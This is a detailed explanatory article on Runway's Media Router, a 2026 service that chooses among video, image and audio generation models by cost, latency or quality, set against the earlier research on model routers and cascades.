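# Runway Media Router: automatic choice between AI models for video, images and audio

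## What Runway launched, and how it came to sell other companies' models

Runway Media Router is a service for software developers that chooses which AI model will produce a requested video, image or piece of audio. The American company Runway, known mainly for its own video models, launched it on 23 July 2026 as part of Runway Dev, its platform for other businesses that build AI media into their products. Runway described the service as the world's first model router for media. The launch date comes from Runway's *API Changelog & Updates*, which, like the company's technical documentation, calls the service Model Router.

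A customer can set the router to favour cost, quality or latency, which is the wait between sending a request and getting the result. The same customer may want different settings for different tasks. Runway gives the example of an app that favours speed when it shows users a preview and quality when it sells them the finished export. The customer saves each set of rules as a configuration, then names that configuration in its requests instead of naming a model.

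### What a developer has to choose between

A generative media model is an AI system that turns a description into an image, a video clip or a sound. Many also accept a photograph or existing footage as input. Most people use these models by typing a prompt on a website. Developers use them through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. For example, an online shop's software can send Runway a product photo with a line of instructions and receive a five-second clip, without anyone at the shop opening Runway's site. Developers call the kind of output (video, image or audio) its modality.

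Runway charges for all this in credits, which it sells to developers for one US cent each. It usually charges by the second for video and by the picture for images. According to the rates Runway published as it added each model, ten seconds of video costs 20 credits (20 cents) with xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite at its lowest resolution, and 1,500 credits ($15) with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in 4K.

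In late October 2026, Runway listed 59 models on the developer platform, and only nine were its own. It had added more than half of the 59 since launching the router three months earlier.

| Kind of model | Models listed | Made by Runway | Added after 23 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 27 | 4 | 16 |
| Image | 19 | 2 | 11 |
| Audio | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Upscaling, frame rate and HDR | 4 | 2 | 2 |
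| Real-time characters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 59 | 9 | 32 |

These models often can't replace one another. Of Runway's four video models, only Gen-4.5 can make a clip from text alone. Gen-4 Turbo needs a starting image, Aleph 2.0 edits existing footage, and Act-Two does motion capture. Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro makes only five- or ten-second clips, while Seedance 2.5 can make clips of up to 30 seconds. Ideogram's image models specialise in legible lettering. Bria trained its FIBO models only on licensed data, which may matter more to a cautious legal department than how the images look.

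When it opened the platform, Runway (2026) told developers that they could swap models by changing one line of code. One line is enough to change the model's name, but a program that requests eight-second clips from Gen-4.5 would also need to change the clip length to switch to Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro, which does not offer eight-second clips.

### From one model to fifty-nine

Runway was founded in 2018, and it had nothing to route in its first years of selling to developers. It opened its API on 16 September 2024 with a single model, Gen-3 Alpha Turbo. Runway (2024) said that only selected partners, including the advertising group Omnicom, could use it at first. McKay, in *Runway Announces API for Generative AI Video Services*, reported a price of five credits per second of video, so a ten-second clip cost 50 cents.

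For about a year, everything Runway added was its own work: Gen-4 Turbo in April 2025, an image model in May, Act-Two in July and the first version of Aleph in August. On 23 September 2025, Runway began selling two Google models alongside them, Veo 3 for video and Nano Banana for images. It added speech from the voice company ElevenLabs two days later. This filled a gap, since Runway still lists no audio model of its own.

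Runway added few models over the winter, but the pace picked up in spring. Between 23 April and 17 July 2026, it added at least thirteen models from other companies, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, and one of its own, the editing model Aleph 2.0. Of the 32 models added between the router's launch and late October, 29 came from other companies.

The pace of new models did not appear to slow in November, at least in Runway's web app, a separate product with its own release notes. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* lists Seedance 2.5 Flash on 12 November, an image model from Kling on the 17th, Ideogram 4.6 on the 19th and an image model from MiniMax on the 20th.

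In August, Runway's chief revenue officer gave the commercial case for a company that trains its own models to sell its rivals' models too. In *The Next Phase of Enterprise Video Generation*, Holcombe (2026) argued that models are converging, that no company selling only models keeps a lead for long, and that companies will compete instead on the product around the model and how efficiently they can deliver it. If so, a company that sells only its own models risks losing customers whenever a rival releases a better one, and selling everybody's models gives it a chance of keeping them.

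The argument also suits Runway's position. Its newest text-to-video model, Gen-4.5, reached the developer platform in February 2026. By late October, ByteDance, Kling, Alibaba, MiniMax, xAI and Google all had newer video models on the platform.

Customers could buy many of these models directly from their makers, but Runway offers them through one API, with one bill and one set of contract terms. Runway says it reviews the security of every outside supplier and negotiates limits on how long each keeps customers' data and whether it may train on that data. Holcombe says Runway also offers uncapped indemnification, a promise to cover the customer if someone brings an intellectual-property claim, and extends it to other companies' models. For a large company, that could matter more than any difference between two video models.

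### Runway Dev: two dates and six customers

Runway Dev opened on 8 July 2026, fifteen days before the router. In the first version of the announcement, dated 8 July, Runway presented the platform without a router and mentioned near the end that it was "building in an intelligent routing layer". Runway (2026) later changed the date to 23 July and added a passage on Media Router, but kept both the promise of a routing layer and the opening line about launching the platform "today". As a result, the current post reads as if the platform launched on 23 July.

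On 8 July Runway introduced a new name and package more than a new business, since the API was already nearly two years old. The package has three parts besides the models. Recipes are ready-made requests for a fixed job, such as adapting an advertisement to another language. Workflows chain several models into one process, and Characters are talking avatars that respond in real time.

Runway names Adobe, ElevenLabs, Shutterstock, Figma Weave, Gamma and Silverside as companies whose teams use the platform. The same six names were in the 8 July version, before the router existed, so they are evidence of demand for the platform but not of who uses the router. ElevenLabs also supplies seven of the platform's eight audio models, and Adobe's venture arm is an investor in Runway.

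Runway also describes some customers without naming them. At one broadcaster, a team of five makes 800 to 1,000 advertisements a year through an automated workflow. A retailer generates more than 1,000 product shots a month, and a food delivery company adapts product videos into 27 languages.

### How big the company is

On 10 February 2026 Runway announced a $315 million funding round led by the investment firm General Atlantic. The other investors included Nvidia, AMD Ventures and Adobe Ventures (Valenzuela, 2026, *New Funding to Scale World Simulation*). Runway did not publish a valuation. The reported figure of $5.3 billion comes from an unnamed person familiar with the deal, cited in Bloomberg Law's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026). The previous round, in April 2025, reportedly valued the company at a little over $3 billion.

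Valenzuela said the new money would go into training world models, systems that simulate an environment and respond to what happens in it. Runway's first world model product for robotics, GWM-1, came out in December 2025 and lets engineers test robots in virtual surroundings. Reselling other companies' models may be partly a way to keep the media catalogue current while Runway's own researchers work on world models, though Runway has not said so.

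Runway's revenue is growing quickly but is behind an earlier plan. The company had reportedly hoped to finish 2025 with $300 million in annualised recurring revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *World model startup Runway closes $315M funding round* (2026). Annualised recurring revenue is current income from subscriptions and contracts, scaled up to a full year.

TMTPost's *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元*, a Chinese report from early September 2026, puts Runway's annual recurring revenue just above $200 million, eight months after the date set for reaching $300 million. More than $40 million of that came in the second quarter. The report also puts revenue per employee at about $520,000, which would mean Runway has a little under 400 employees.

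That pace of growth fits Holcombe's statement in August that the business had more than doubled during the year. He also reported net revenue retention above 300%, which means that existing customers' spending had more than tripled since an earlier period, usually a year before. Holcombe did not say whether the figure covers every customer or only the larger accounts. His numbers also don't separate developers from people who use Runway's web app, so they don't show how much business passes through Runway Dev, let alone through the router.

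### The problem Runway says it is solving

Runway's case for the product, made at the launch, is that teams often keep using a model long after it has stopped being the right one. The company also wrote that customers had said they did not want to become "part-time model researchers". Runway gave no numbers for how often teams keep a model too long or what it costs them.

The turnover on its own platform makes the complaint believable. A team that had compared every available model on launch day would have found 32 new ones by late October. And a fixed choice can do worse than go stale. On 30 July, a week after the router appeared, Runway withdrew Gen-3 Alpha Turbo, the model with which it had opened the API, along with the first Aleph, which had been on sale for two days less than a year. Requests that name either model now fail. Any customer whose software still asked for them had to change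 it or lose the feature. (The replacements that Runway suggested were all its own models.)

Still, a new model is not always better for a given job, and some teams have good reasons to keep using an older one. A brand may want this month's clips to look like last month's. A team may have spent weeks learning how to phrase instructions for one model, and those skills may not carry over to the next.

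Runway illustrated the point with oddly small savings. It wrote that a fraction of a cent, or a few milliseconds, becomes a material cost across a million requests a year. Half a cent on each of a million requests is $5,000. For the retailer with 1,000 product shots a month, it comes to about $60 a year. Five milliseconds on each of a million requests adds up to 83 minutes, but no user would notice a five-millisecond delay.

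The price differences between models are far larger than that. For ten-second clips, a difference of one credit per second adds up to $100,000 over the same million requests, and the rates on Runway Dev often differ by much more than one credit.

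## Routers before July 2026, for language models and for media

Developers who build on language models, the systems behind chatbots, had to choose among many models at different prices years before video developers did. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $30 for every million tokens (fragments of words) it read, about 150 times as much as the far smaller GPT-J, according to *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The small model was often good enough for easy questions, so researchers built model routers, software that chooses which of several models will handle each request.

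### The formula behind most routers

Researchers have largely settled on one way of stating the problem, as Wang (2026), in *VidRouteBench*, notes. For a request x, the router picks the model m with the highest value of

q(x, m) − λ × c(x, m)

Here q is the router's prediction of model m's quality on the request, and c is the model's cost. λ (lambda) is how much extra quality each additional dollar must buy for the router to choose a more expensive model. When λ is zero, the router ignores price and always chooses the model with the highest predicted quality. As λ rises, the router gives up more quality to save money, until it always chooses the cheapest model.

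*Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula by maximizing average quality for a given average cost. A tighter cost budget means a larger λ.

Suppose a cheap video model charges $0.50 a clip and an expensive one charges $2.50, and the router predicts quality on a scale from 0 to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Request | Cheap model | Expensive model | Quality gained per extra dollar |
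|---|---|---|---|
| A mug turning on a white table | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Two dancers spinning in a crowd | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With λ at 0.1, the mug scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 on the cheap model and 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 on the expensive one, so it goes to the cheap model. The dancers score 0.35 and 0.55, so they go to the expensive one. The average clip then costs $1.50 instead of $2.50, and average quality falls only from 0.82 to 0.80. Both requests would go to the expensive model if λ were below 0.02, and to the cheap one if it were above 0.20.

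People often describe routing more loosely, as finding the cheapest model that is good enough, but this can lead to a different choice. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example with two requests for which the better model costs the same amount extra. The better model would raise quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on the first request and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the second. A router that requires a quality of at least 0.80 would use the better model only for the first request, gaining 0.01 instead of 0.19.

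The hard part of the formula is q, because prices are listed but the router has to estimate quality before the result exists. Elbakoury and colleagues show how much the savings depend on that estimate. Suppose a cheap model is right 90% of the time, an expensive one is right 99% of the time and costs 25 times as much, and the customer wants 98% accuracy. A router that can't predict which requests the cheap model will get wrong has to send 89% of them to the expensive model, which saves only about 11% compared with using the expensive model for everything. If a router could safely send all but 5% of requests to the cheap model, the bill would be less than a tenth of what the expensive model alone would cost.

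### Rules, cascades and learned routers

The simplest router is a set of fixed rules. A developer might send every preview to a cheap model and every final export to an expensive one. Rules need no training, and their choices are predictable. They suit requirements that must hold every time, such as sending all medical questions to the strongest model, but they are much worse at judging difficulty. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that "Is this contract valid?" is only four words but may take legal expertise to answer, while pulling every email address out of a long document is easy.

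A cascade tries the cheap model first and scores its answer. If the score is above a set threshold, the customer gets the answer. Otherwise, the cascade discards it and tries the next model up, until an answer passes or no models remain.

Chen and colleagues built cascades of three models each. In one test, the task was to determine what financial headlines implied about the price of gold. The cascade sent each headline to GPT-J first, and a small scoring program rated the answer between 0 and 1. If the score was above 0.96, the cascade accepted the answer. Otherwise it sent the headline to J1-L, a model from AI21, and accepted any answer that scored above 0.37. Only the remaining headlines went to GPT-4. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheaper models were sometimes right when GPT-4 was wrong.

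When Chen and colleagues aimed only to match the best single model's accuracy, they saved 98% on the headlines, 73% on a legal task and 59% on reading comprehension. The 98% figure became famous, but it comes from a task with four possible answers. The scoring program also needed labelled examples similar to later questions, and a company with varied requests may not have them.

A learned router chooses a model before any model has answered. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained routers to choose between a strong model, such as GPT-4, and a weaker one, such as Mixtral-8x7B. Their main training data was about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The router learned from these votes to estimate the probability that the strong model would give the better answer to a new prompt. The developer sets a threshold,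 and the router uses the strong model only when this probability is at or above it. Raising the threshold saves money, much as raising λ does.

The routers built by Ong and colleagues more than halved costs on public tests with little loss of quality, and they also worked on pairs of models not used in training. But their advantage over random selection was sometimes modest. In one example, the router had to send 37% of requests to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between GPT-4 and the weaker model, compared with 50% for random selection.

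Each request in this design goes to one model, so users don't wait for a failed first attempt, but the router has to choose that model before there is an answer to evaluate. According to *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024), routing works better when quality is easy to predict beforehand, and a cascade works better when quality is easy to judge afterwards.

### What the savings look like in 2026

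A router can look good on a test its own makers chose. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran ten routing methods through the same tests. Its cost tests used 13 leading language models and compared each router with simply sending everything to GPT-5, the best single model in the group.

The best methods were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others did worse than GPT-5 alone. FrugalGPT was among the methods that struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The automatic router from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5. That comparison is not quite fair, because it chose from OpenRouter's own list of models, which the researchers could not change.

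The 2026 tests were harder and GPT-5 was a tougher model to match, so the fall from 98% to about 32% doesn't show that routers got worse. But 32% is probably a better guide to what a language-model router can save now, though it was the best of several results.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that the leading routers gave similar results, perhaps because they mostly learned broad patterns, such as which model is good at mathematics. They often missed the exceptions. In a separate test with 20 small models, two of the leading routers picked a model that answered correctly only about a quarter of the time when no more than three could do so. Adding more models brought less and less benefit, and a small, well-chosen group could beat a larger group picked at random. If that carries over to media, customers may do better by approving a handful of Runway's 59 models than by allowing them all.

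### Microsoft's router

By late 2025, Microsoft was selling developers a model router as part of Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft describes the router as a small trained model. It reads the whole request, including any earlier conversation, estimates how difficult the request is and which model would handle it best, and forwards it to that model. The response includes the name of the model that produced it.

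Developers can choose between three modes:

- Balanced, the default, looks for the best combination of quality and cost.
- Cost strongly favours cheaper models and accepts somewhat lower quality on complex prompts.
- Quality takes the model with the highest expected quality, whatever the price.

Quality mode therefore behaves like the formula with λ set to zero, and the other two modes behave like the formula with higher values of λ, although Microsoft describes the modes only in words.

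The first listed version of Microsoft's router, from May 2025, chose among four OpenAI models. The November 2025 version could choose among 22 models from five companies. Developers can limit the router to models they have approved, and it then won't use new ones until someone adds them. Microsoft advises developers who need the same model every time to call that model directly.

Even language models are not fully interchangeable. Microsoft warns that when its router picks certain reasoning models, it ignores the developer's setting for temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. A chatbot usually still works without that setting, but a media router that ignored the requested clip length or the customer's starting image would produce something useless. Runway says media had no equivalent for so long mainly because the models differ too much in what they can produce. A media router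 has to work out which models can do the job before it compares them.

### Routing between image models

Research on media routers began with images, where most models do the same basic job of turning text into a picture. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (October 2024) describes a method that picks an image model for each prompt, scores the result, and uses the score to improve later choices. *Adaptive Routing of Text-to-Image Generation Requests* (November 2024) addresses the choice between a large model in the cloud and a light one that runs closer to the user.

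Li, Chen and colleagues gave their 2025 router nine options, eight of which were versions or settings of a single model, Stable Diffusion XL. Models of this type start from random noise and remove it in steps. More steps usually take more computing, and a picture of a white wall needs fewer steps than one of a crowded park. The ninth option was Infinity, an unrelated model that needed the least computing of the nine.

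The researchers took 18,384 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and 97,841 prompts from DiffusionDB, written by real users. They set aside a tenth of each collection for testing. They generated four images per prompt with each option, scored the images automatically, and trained a program to predict the scores from the prompt alone. They then applied the formula to the predicted scores.

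On the DiffusionDB prompts, the router used half as much computing as Stable Diffusion XL with 100 steps, the option that uses the most, and matched it on a measure of how well images fit the prompt. Li, Chen and colleagues report that the router matched the same option on sharpness with 0.13% of the computing. The router deserves little credit for the sharpness result, because a developer could have saved just as much computing by always using Infinity, which produced sharper images than the 100-step option and uses 0.13% as much computing.

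A score designed to reflect human preferences is a better test. Infinity was again the best single option, with 1.029. The router scored 1.086 and perfect choices would have scored 1.446, so the router achieved about a seventh of the possible improvement over Infinity.

The method also assumes a fixed list of models. Adding a model requires generating more images and retraining the router. Runway's platform added 32 models in about three months, so this work would be constant there.

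### Why a failed attempt costs more in video

A cascade is appealing for video because people can recognise a bad clip more easily than a router can predict one. However, as Wang points out, the customer has already paid to generate the clip by the time anyone can judge it, and having an automatic judge go through the frames adds to the cost.

The arithmetic is simple for two models. Elbakoury and colleagues write the average cost of a cascade as

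cost of the cheap model + (1 − a) × cost of the expensive model

where a is the share of cheap results that pass. The cascade saves money only if a is larger than the cheap model's price divided by the expensive model's price. For a $0.50 model and a $2.50 model, at least one cheap clip in five has to pass just to break even. If the prices were $1.00 and $1.40, more than 71% would have to pass. For GPT-J and GPT-4 in 2023, going by what each charged to read text, less than 1% would have been enough.

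In the example of the mug and the dancers, even a cascade with a perfect, free judge would cost more than a router that predicts correctly. With the cascade, the mug clip costs $0.50. The dancers clip costs $3.00, because the customer pays for the bad version as well as the good one. The average is $1.75, compared with $1.50 for the router. For the dancers, the customer also waits for two generations instead of one.

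Quick previews don't solve this problem. Wang made four rough drafts in very few steps, chose the best and rendered it again at full quality. The chosen draft produced the best full-quality clip only 28% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

In *TasteRoute*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade modelled on FrugalGPT against other ways of choosing among 30 video generators. Nine people, five of them professional video creators, rated 3,128 videos. With a limit of $2 per request, the cascade picked the raters' favourite 38.2% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a learned router and 39.7% for looking up which model had done well on similar prompts.

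Poor judging probably explains part of the cascade's weakness. Tam and colleagues tested another design that generates a clip, checks it and tries again if necessary. It found the favourite 33.6% of the time with an automatic judge and 58.0% with human ratings. But human judgements also vary. When two text-to-video clips had no obvious defects, two raters preferred the same one only 57% of the time.

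Extra attempts can still be worthwhile if they are cheap enough. Wang generated four clips with a small open model, kept the one an automatic judge preferred, and got a better score than a single clip from a much larger model. Both approaches cost about 30 cents. Random variation between attempts mattered slightly more than choosing the ideal model for every prompt. But the score was also automatic and agreed with people's preferences only 68.7% of the time, so the result needs checking with human viewers.

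Choosing a model by reading the prompt may also help less with commercial video models than the research on language models suggests. Wang found almost no predictable pattern in which of twelve closed models suited which prompt, but among open models at different settings, a router could learn which prompts would still give good results with less compute. Tam and colleagues found a small benefit from matching the prompt to one of 30 generators, many of them commercial. Always using the best overall generator picked the raters' favourite 36.6% of the time, compared with 37.0% for fixed rules that matched generators to types of prompt and 39.9% for a learned router.

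### Was Runway first?

Runway calls Media Router "the world's first model router for generative media models", and also the first "preference-optimized" one.

The idea was not new in research. The earliest of the image routers described here appeared 21 months before Runway's launch, and Li, Chen and colleagues had a working router and published code. But a company that wanted to use such code would have had to collect the models, train the router and keep it up to date itself. Some papers described routing as a new subject even after others had worked on it. In November 2024, a month after PAK-UCB, *Adaptive Routing of Text-to-Image Generation Requests* said that no previous work on the subject existed. In October 2026, three months after Runway began selling routing between video models, Tam and colleagues called it "unexplored".

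Some earlier products chose the model for their users. VideoGenAI, a video-generation service, advertised routing for each prompt on a web page saved on 19 April 2026, three months before Runway's launch. The company wrote that its router picked whichever of several models, including Runway's, scored highest for that type of video. Its higher-priced plans included an API, and developers could require Runway's Gen-4.5 by adding a hint to a request.

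If the product worked as advertised, it was a model router for generative media in any ordinary sense. But the page is marketing, and not very careful, since VideoGenAI gives its typical rendering time as 28 seconds in one place and 42 in another. The page is therefore weak evidence of how well the product chose between models, though it is good evidence that someone was selling the idea before Runway.

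Runway gives customers more control than VideoGenAI, which advertised a router that chose the model automatically but could be overridden. Runway lets developers save their own rules, including a price cap and lists of permitted models, and apply them to video, images and audio. It may well have been the first to sell that combination, but its broader claim to the first model router for generative media is wrong if VideoGenAI's router worked at all. The "preference-optimized" part was new mainly to media, since Microsoft's router for text already let developers choose between cost and quality and restrict the list of models.

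## How the router chooses a model

*Model Routers*, the overview page of Runway's documentation, describes how Media Router chooses in two steps. The router first narrows the catalogue to the eligible models, those that can do what the request asks and that the customer's rules allow. It then picks the best of them on cost, latency or quality, whichever the customer has chosen.

### One request from start to finish

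Runway's *Generating through a Model Router* gives developers a sample request for five seconds of 16:9 video, starting from a photograph of the Eiffel Tower. The prompt is "A timelapse on a sunny day with clouds flying by". The request specifies a configuration called "preview-fast" instead of a model.

Runway doesn't give the settings behind that name. Suppose the customer has set the router to favour latency, put Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro on the deny list, and capped the price at 60 credits per video. Suppose also that the request is for 720p video.

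The endpoint, the web address that receives the request, determines whether the router chooses a video, image or audio model. Runway has one endpoint for each type, and the same configuration works with all three. This request goes to the video endpoint, so the router chooses only among video models.

Runway lists the other filters in its API schema, which specifies what each request and response can contain. The router checks whether each model has the necessary features, allows a prompt of that length, and accepts the files supplied. It then applies the customer's allow list or deny list. Last, it estimates what the request would cost on each remaining model and removes any model above the cap.

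Six models would fare as follows, going by the limits and rates that Runway had published by mid-October 2026. (These are calculations, not results from the router.)

| Model | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | Removed | Makes images, not video |
| Aleph 2.0 | Removed | Edits existing footage, and the request has only a photograph |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro | Removed | On the deny list |
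| Seedance 2.5 | Removed | Would cost 150 credits |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Eligible | Would cost 51 credits |
| WAN 3.0 | Eligible | Would cost 50 credits |

If the catalogue contained only these six models, the router would now choose between Gemini Omni Flash and WAN 3.0. With the latency setting, it would choose whichever it ranks as faster. With the cost setting, it should choose WAN 3.0, which is one credit cheaper because Gemini Omni Flash charges extra for the starting image.

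Media Router applies the cap before it ranks the models, so it excludes Seedance 2.5 even if the customer prefers quality and that model would have ranked highest. If the router chose the highest-ranked model first and checked the cap afterwards, it would have to exceed the budget or reject the request, even though two affordable models could fulfil it.

A model has to pass every filter, so the order of the filters doesn't affect which models pass, but it does affect what the customer learns when none do.

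### What the request leaves out

The sample request omits options that can affect the router's choice. It doesn't specify a resolution, for instance, so the router uses a default. Runway's schema doesn't list this default, but the response includes it. Since many models charge more for higher resolutions, a customer who cares about cost should probably specify the resolution in every request.

If the request doesn't mention sound, the chosen model's own default applies. Kling 3.0 Standard adds sound by default, which raises the price of a five-second clip from 45 credits to 65. Under a cap of 60 credits, the model would remain eligible if the customer asked for a silent clip, but would probably be excluded if the customer didn't mention sound.

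The router removes models that don't support the requested aspect ratio, but some models, including Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite, copy the aspect ratio of the starting image. Runway doesn't explain whether the router treats such a model as supporting 16:9 when the starting image is square.

The filters work similarly for images and audio. A request for ten images at once rules out Ideogram 4.5, which makes at most eight, and Nano Banana 2.1, which makes at most four. A request to clone a voice from a recording goes only to models that can clone voices. In August, only Runway's own two image models accepted a seed, a number that helps make a result repeatable. The schema doesn't specify whether including a seed rules out other companies' models or has no effect on them.

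All these options must fit one common format, so customers lose some features specific to one model. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 reference images when a developer calls it directly, but in August a routed video request could include at most four. Runway recommends calling a model directly when a job should always use it.

### Lists of permitted models

By default every model in the catalogue is available to the router, and new ones become available as soon as Runway adds them. Runway's *Configuring a Model Router* describes two ways to restrict this:

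- With an allow list, the router considers only the models on the list and never adds new ones.
- With a deny list, it considers everything except the models on the list, including models that Runway adds later.

Either list can mix video, image and audio models. In late October, an allow list of 50 models and a deny list of the other nine would have left the same 50 available. The two would differ after the next new release, because only the deny list would let the router use the new model. A company whose lawyers must approve every model needs the allow list, which also protects it from an unexpected change of model.

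### Choosing among the eligible models

Each configuration has one optimization preference. According to Runway, the router favours the least expensive eligible model if the preference is cost, the fastest if it is latency, and the highest-quality one if it is quality.

Runway's quality setting corresponds to a λ of zero in the formula that most research routers use, and its cost setting corresponds to a very large λ. Runway has no setting between the two, whereas Microsoft's text router has a balanced mode.

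A customer can partly approximate the effect of λ by choosing quality and setting a cap, but this gives less precise control. In the earlier example, the expensive model cost $2.50 a clip and was slightly better for the mug and much better for the dancers. If the customer chooses quality and sets the cap at $2.50 or above, the router sends both clips to the expensive model. With a lower cap, or with the cost setting, it sends both to the cheap model.

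So if the router follows its preference strictly, no single configuration sends the mug to one model and the dancers to the other. The customer can still get that result by creating two configurations and having its own software choose between them for each clip. But that software must then judge whether a request needs the better model, which is the hardest part of the routing.

### What the customer gets back

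Video takes time to generate, so the first response contains a task number that the program can use to collect the clip later. It also includes the model chosen, the company that supplies it, the configuration's name, the preference and cap in force, and the cost.

Runway's page about generating calls this the "realized cost", which suggests the final amount, but the schema describes it as an estimate at current prices. An estimate makes more sense, because the response arrives before the clip exists. The customer can check the figure against a separate usage report, but that report gives totals for each model and day, not for each clip.

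At launch, Runway promised that the response would identify "exactly which model was used and why". The response explains little about the why, because it repeats the customer's own settings but has no field for scores, the second choice or the list of eligible models. For example, it would show that the router chose WAN 3.0 under a latency setting, but not the router's speed estimate for WAN 3.0 or which models it ranked above.

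### When no model qualifies

If the filters remove every model, the router returns a "no eligible model" error and generates nothing. It doesn't lower the resolution or shorten the clip to find a match. An error is better than a clip of the wrong length for anyone delivering to a fixed specification.

The error includes more detail than a successful response. It lists the filters in the order they ran, the models that remained after each one, and the filter or filters that left no models.

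Suppose a customer's allow list contains only Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro, and the program requests an eight-second clip. That model makes only five- or ten-second clips, so an early filter removes it. The allow list then removes all the remaining models. The error might identify the allow list as the cause, although the requested length contributed just as much. A developer who reads the full list of models left after each filter can see that Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro was removed before the allow list was applied.

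A request also fails if it names a deleted configuration, even if the models it would have used are all still available. Or it can pass the filters and then fail because the chosen model rejects one of its inputs. Runway doesn't say that the router tries the next model in that case.

### Dry runs

A developer can test a configuration with a dry run by adding one setting to an ordinary request. The router then runs the full selection process and reports the model it would use and the estimated cost, without generating or charging for anything. The dry run returns a "no eligible model" error if the real request would. Dry runs still count towards Runway's limits on how often an account can send requests.

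Runway advises developers to keep the test and the real request identical apart from that one setting. Even then, the router may choose a different model for the real request if Runway has changed a price or added a faster model since the test. An allow list can keep new models out.

In September, developers could make dry runs through the API or in Runway's web portal. Runway's code libraries didn't yet support them, and the company had described that support as "coming soon" since July.

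### Editing configurations, by hand or by agent

A customer can change a configuration's settings at any time, but not the short name that requests use for it. Each edit creates a new version, which applies only to requests made afterwards. Because the name stays the same, a marketing team can switch its previews from prioritizing low latency to prioritizing low cost without asking anyone to change the product's code.

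Editing a configuration also makes old results harder to explain. According to the schema, the response includes the configuration's name, preference and cap, but no version number and no allow or deny list. If a client asks in March why a clip from January came from a certain model, the stored response may not be enough to reconstruct the rules. Customers who expect such questions should keep a record of their edits.

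Software can create, edit and delete configurations too. Runway recommends this procedure for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision:

1. Create a configuration or update an existing one.
2. Make a dry run with the intended request.
3. Read the chosen model, the estimated cost and the settings, and adjust the configuration or the request if the model or the cost is wrong.
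4. Send the real request and wait for the result.
5. If no model qualifies, add models to the allow list, raise the cap, or relax the requirements for length or shape, and then make another dry run.

The last step weakens the cap as a control on spending. The router can't exceed the cap, but an agent that follows these instructions may raise it whenever the cap blocks a request. A company that wants a firm budget would have to let the agent use configurations but not edit them, or set another limit that the agent can't change. Runway limits how many credits an account can buy each month, but that limit covers everything the account does.

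### Where the announcement and the documentation differ

Runway published the launch announcement and the documentation in the same week, but they don't describe quite the same product.

| Setting | Launch announcement | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Scores models against cost, quality and latency preferences | One preference per configuration |
| Price cap | Dollars per second of video, or per image | Credits per generation, set separately for video, images and audio |
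| Allow and deny lists | Models or whole providers | Models, identified by name |

A per-second price cap and a per-generation cap can lead to different choices. A cap of 12 cents per second would allow a model that charges 12 credits per second to make a clip of any length. A cap of 60 credits per generation allows that model to make a five-second clip but not a ten-second one. A ten-second clip would need a model that charges at most six credits per second, and a fifteen-second clip would need one that charges at most four. Under the documented per-generation cap, longer clips go to cheaper models or fail. A customer whose users choose the clip length may need a separate configuration for each length.

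A request for ten images counts as one generation, so a cap of 40 credits allows one image at 40 credits or ten at four credits each. Some models have a minimum charge. Seedance 2.5, for example, costs at least 80 credits however short the clip, so any lower cap rules it out.

A customer who wants to avoid a particular company needs to know whether the router's lists accept only model names. If they do, the customer has to list each of that company's models. With a deny list, the company's next model would be eligible as soon as Runway added it to the router, until someone noticed and added it to the list.

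The preference is the hardest of the three differences to settle. The announcement first tells customers to choose between cost, latency and quality, but later describes scores across all three. The schema partly fits both descriptions, because it has a single preference but calls it a "soft weighting" for scoring eligible models.

If the weighting is soft, the cost setting might not always pick the cheapest model. Suppose one eligible model costs 50 credits and another costs 51 but is far better. A strict cost setting would pick the first, but a weighted score could pick the second. Many customers would be glad of that choice, but they couldn't count on getting the lowest price. Prices are public, so anyone can check this with dry runs.

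The documentation is the safer guide for a developer because it describes the settings the software accepts. It has also stayed consistent. The current overview page, like an earlier version, describes one preference and a price cap for each modality. The instructions for generating were the same in September as in July. The changelog has no further entry about the router between its launch and mid-October.

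By 12 August, the schema included an unannounced option for busy periods, which the launch-day page on configurations doesn't mention. Runway limits how many generations an account can run at once on each model. When the option is on, the router skips any eligible model on which the account has reached its limit and takes the next in the ranking. If the account has reached its limit on every eligible model, the router goes back to its first choice and the request waits in a queue. The response lists the models the router skipped.

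The option could be important to a customer who prefers low latency, since even the fastest model will take longer to return a clip if ten others are already waiting for it. A customer who prefers quality might rather wait for the best model than accept the second-best.

### What Runway does not disclose

Runway explains the filters in far more detail than the ranking. It hasn't said whether its quality ranking is based on human ratings, automatic scores, customers' behaviour or the judgement of its own staff. It also hasn't said whether each model has a single quality score or separate scores for tasks such as text-to-video and image-to-video. A single score would mislead some customers, because a model that makes excellent clips from text may be mediocre at animating a photograph.

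To rank models by latency, Runway may use each model's average time, its time for clips of the requested length and resolution, or its speed in the last few minutes. Only the last would account for a temporary slowdown at a supplier.

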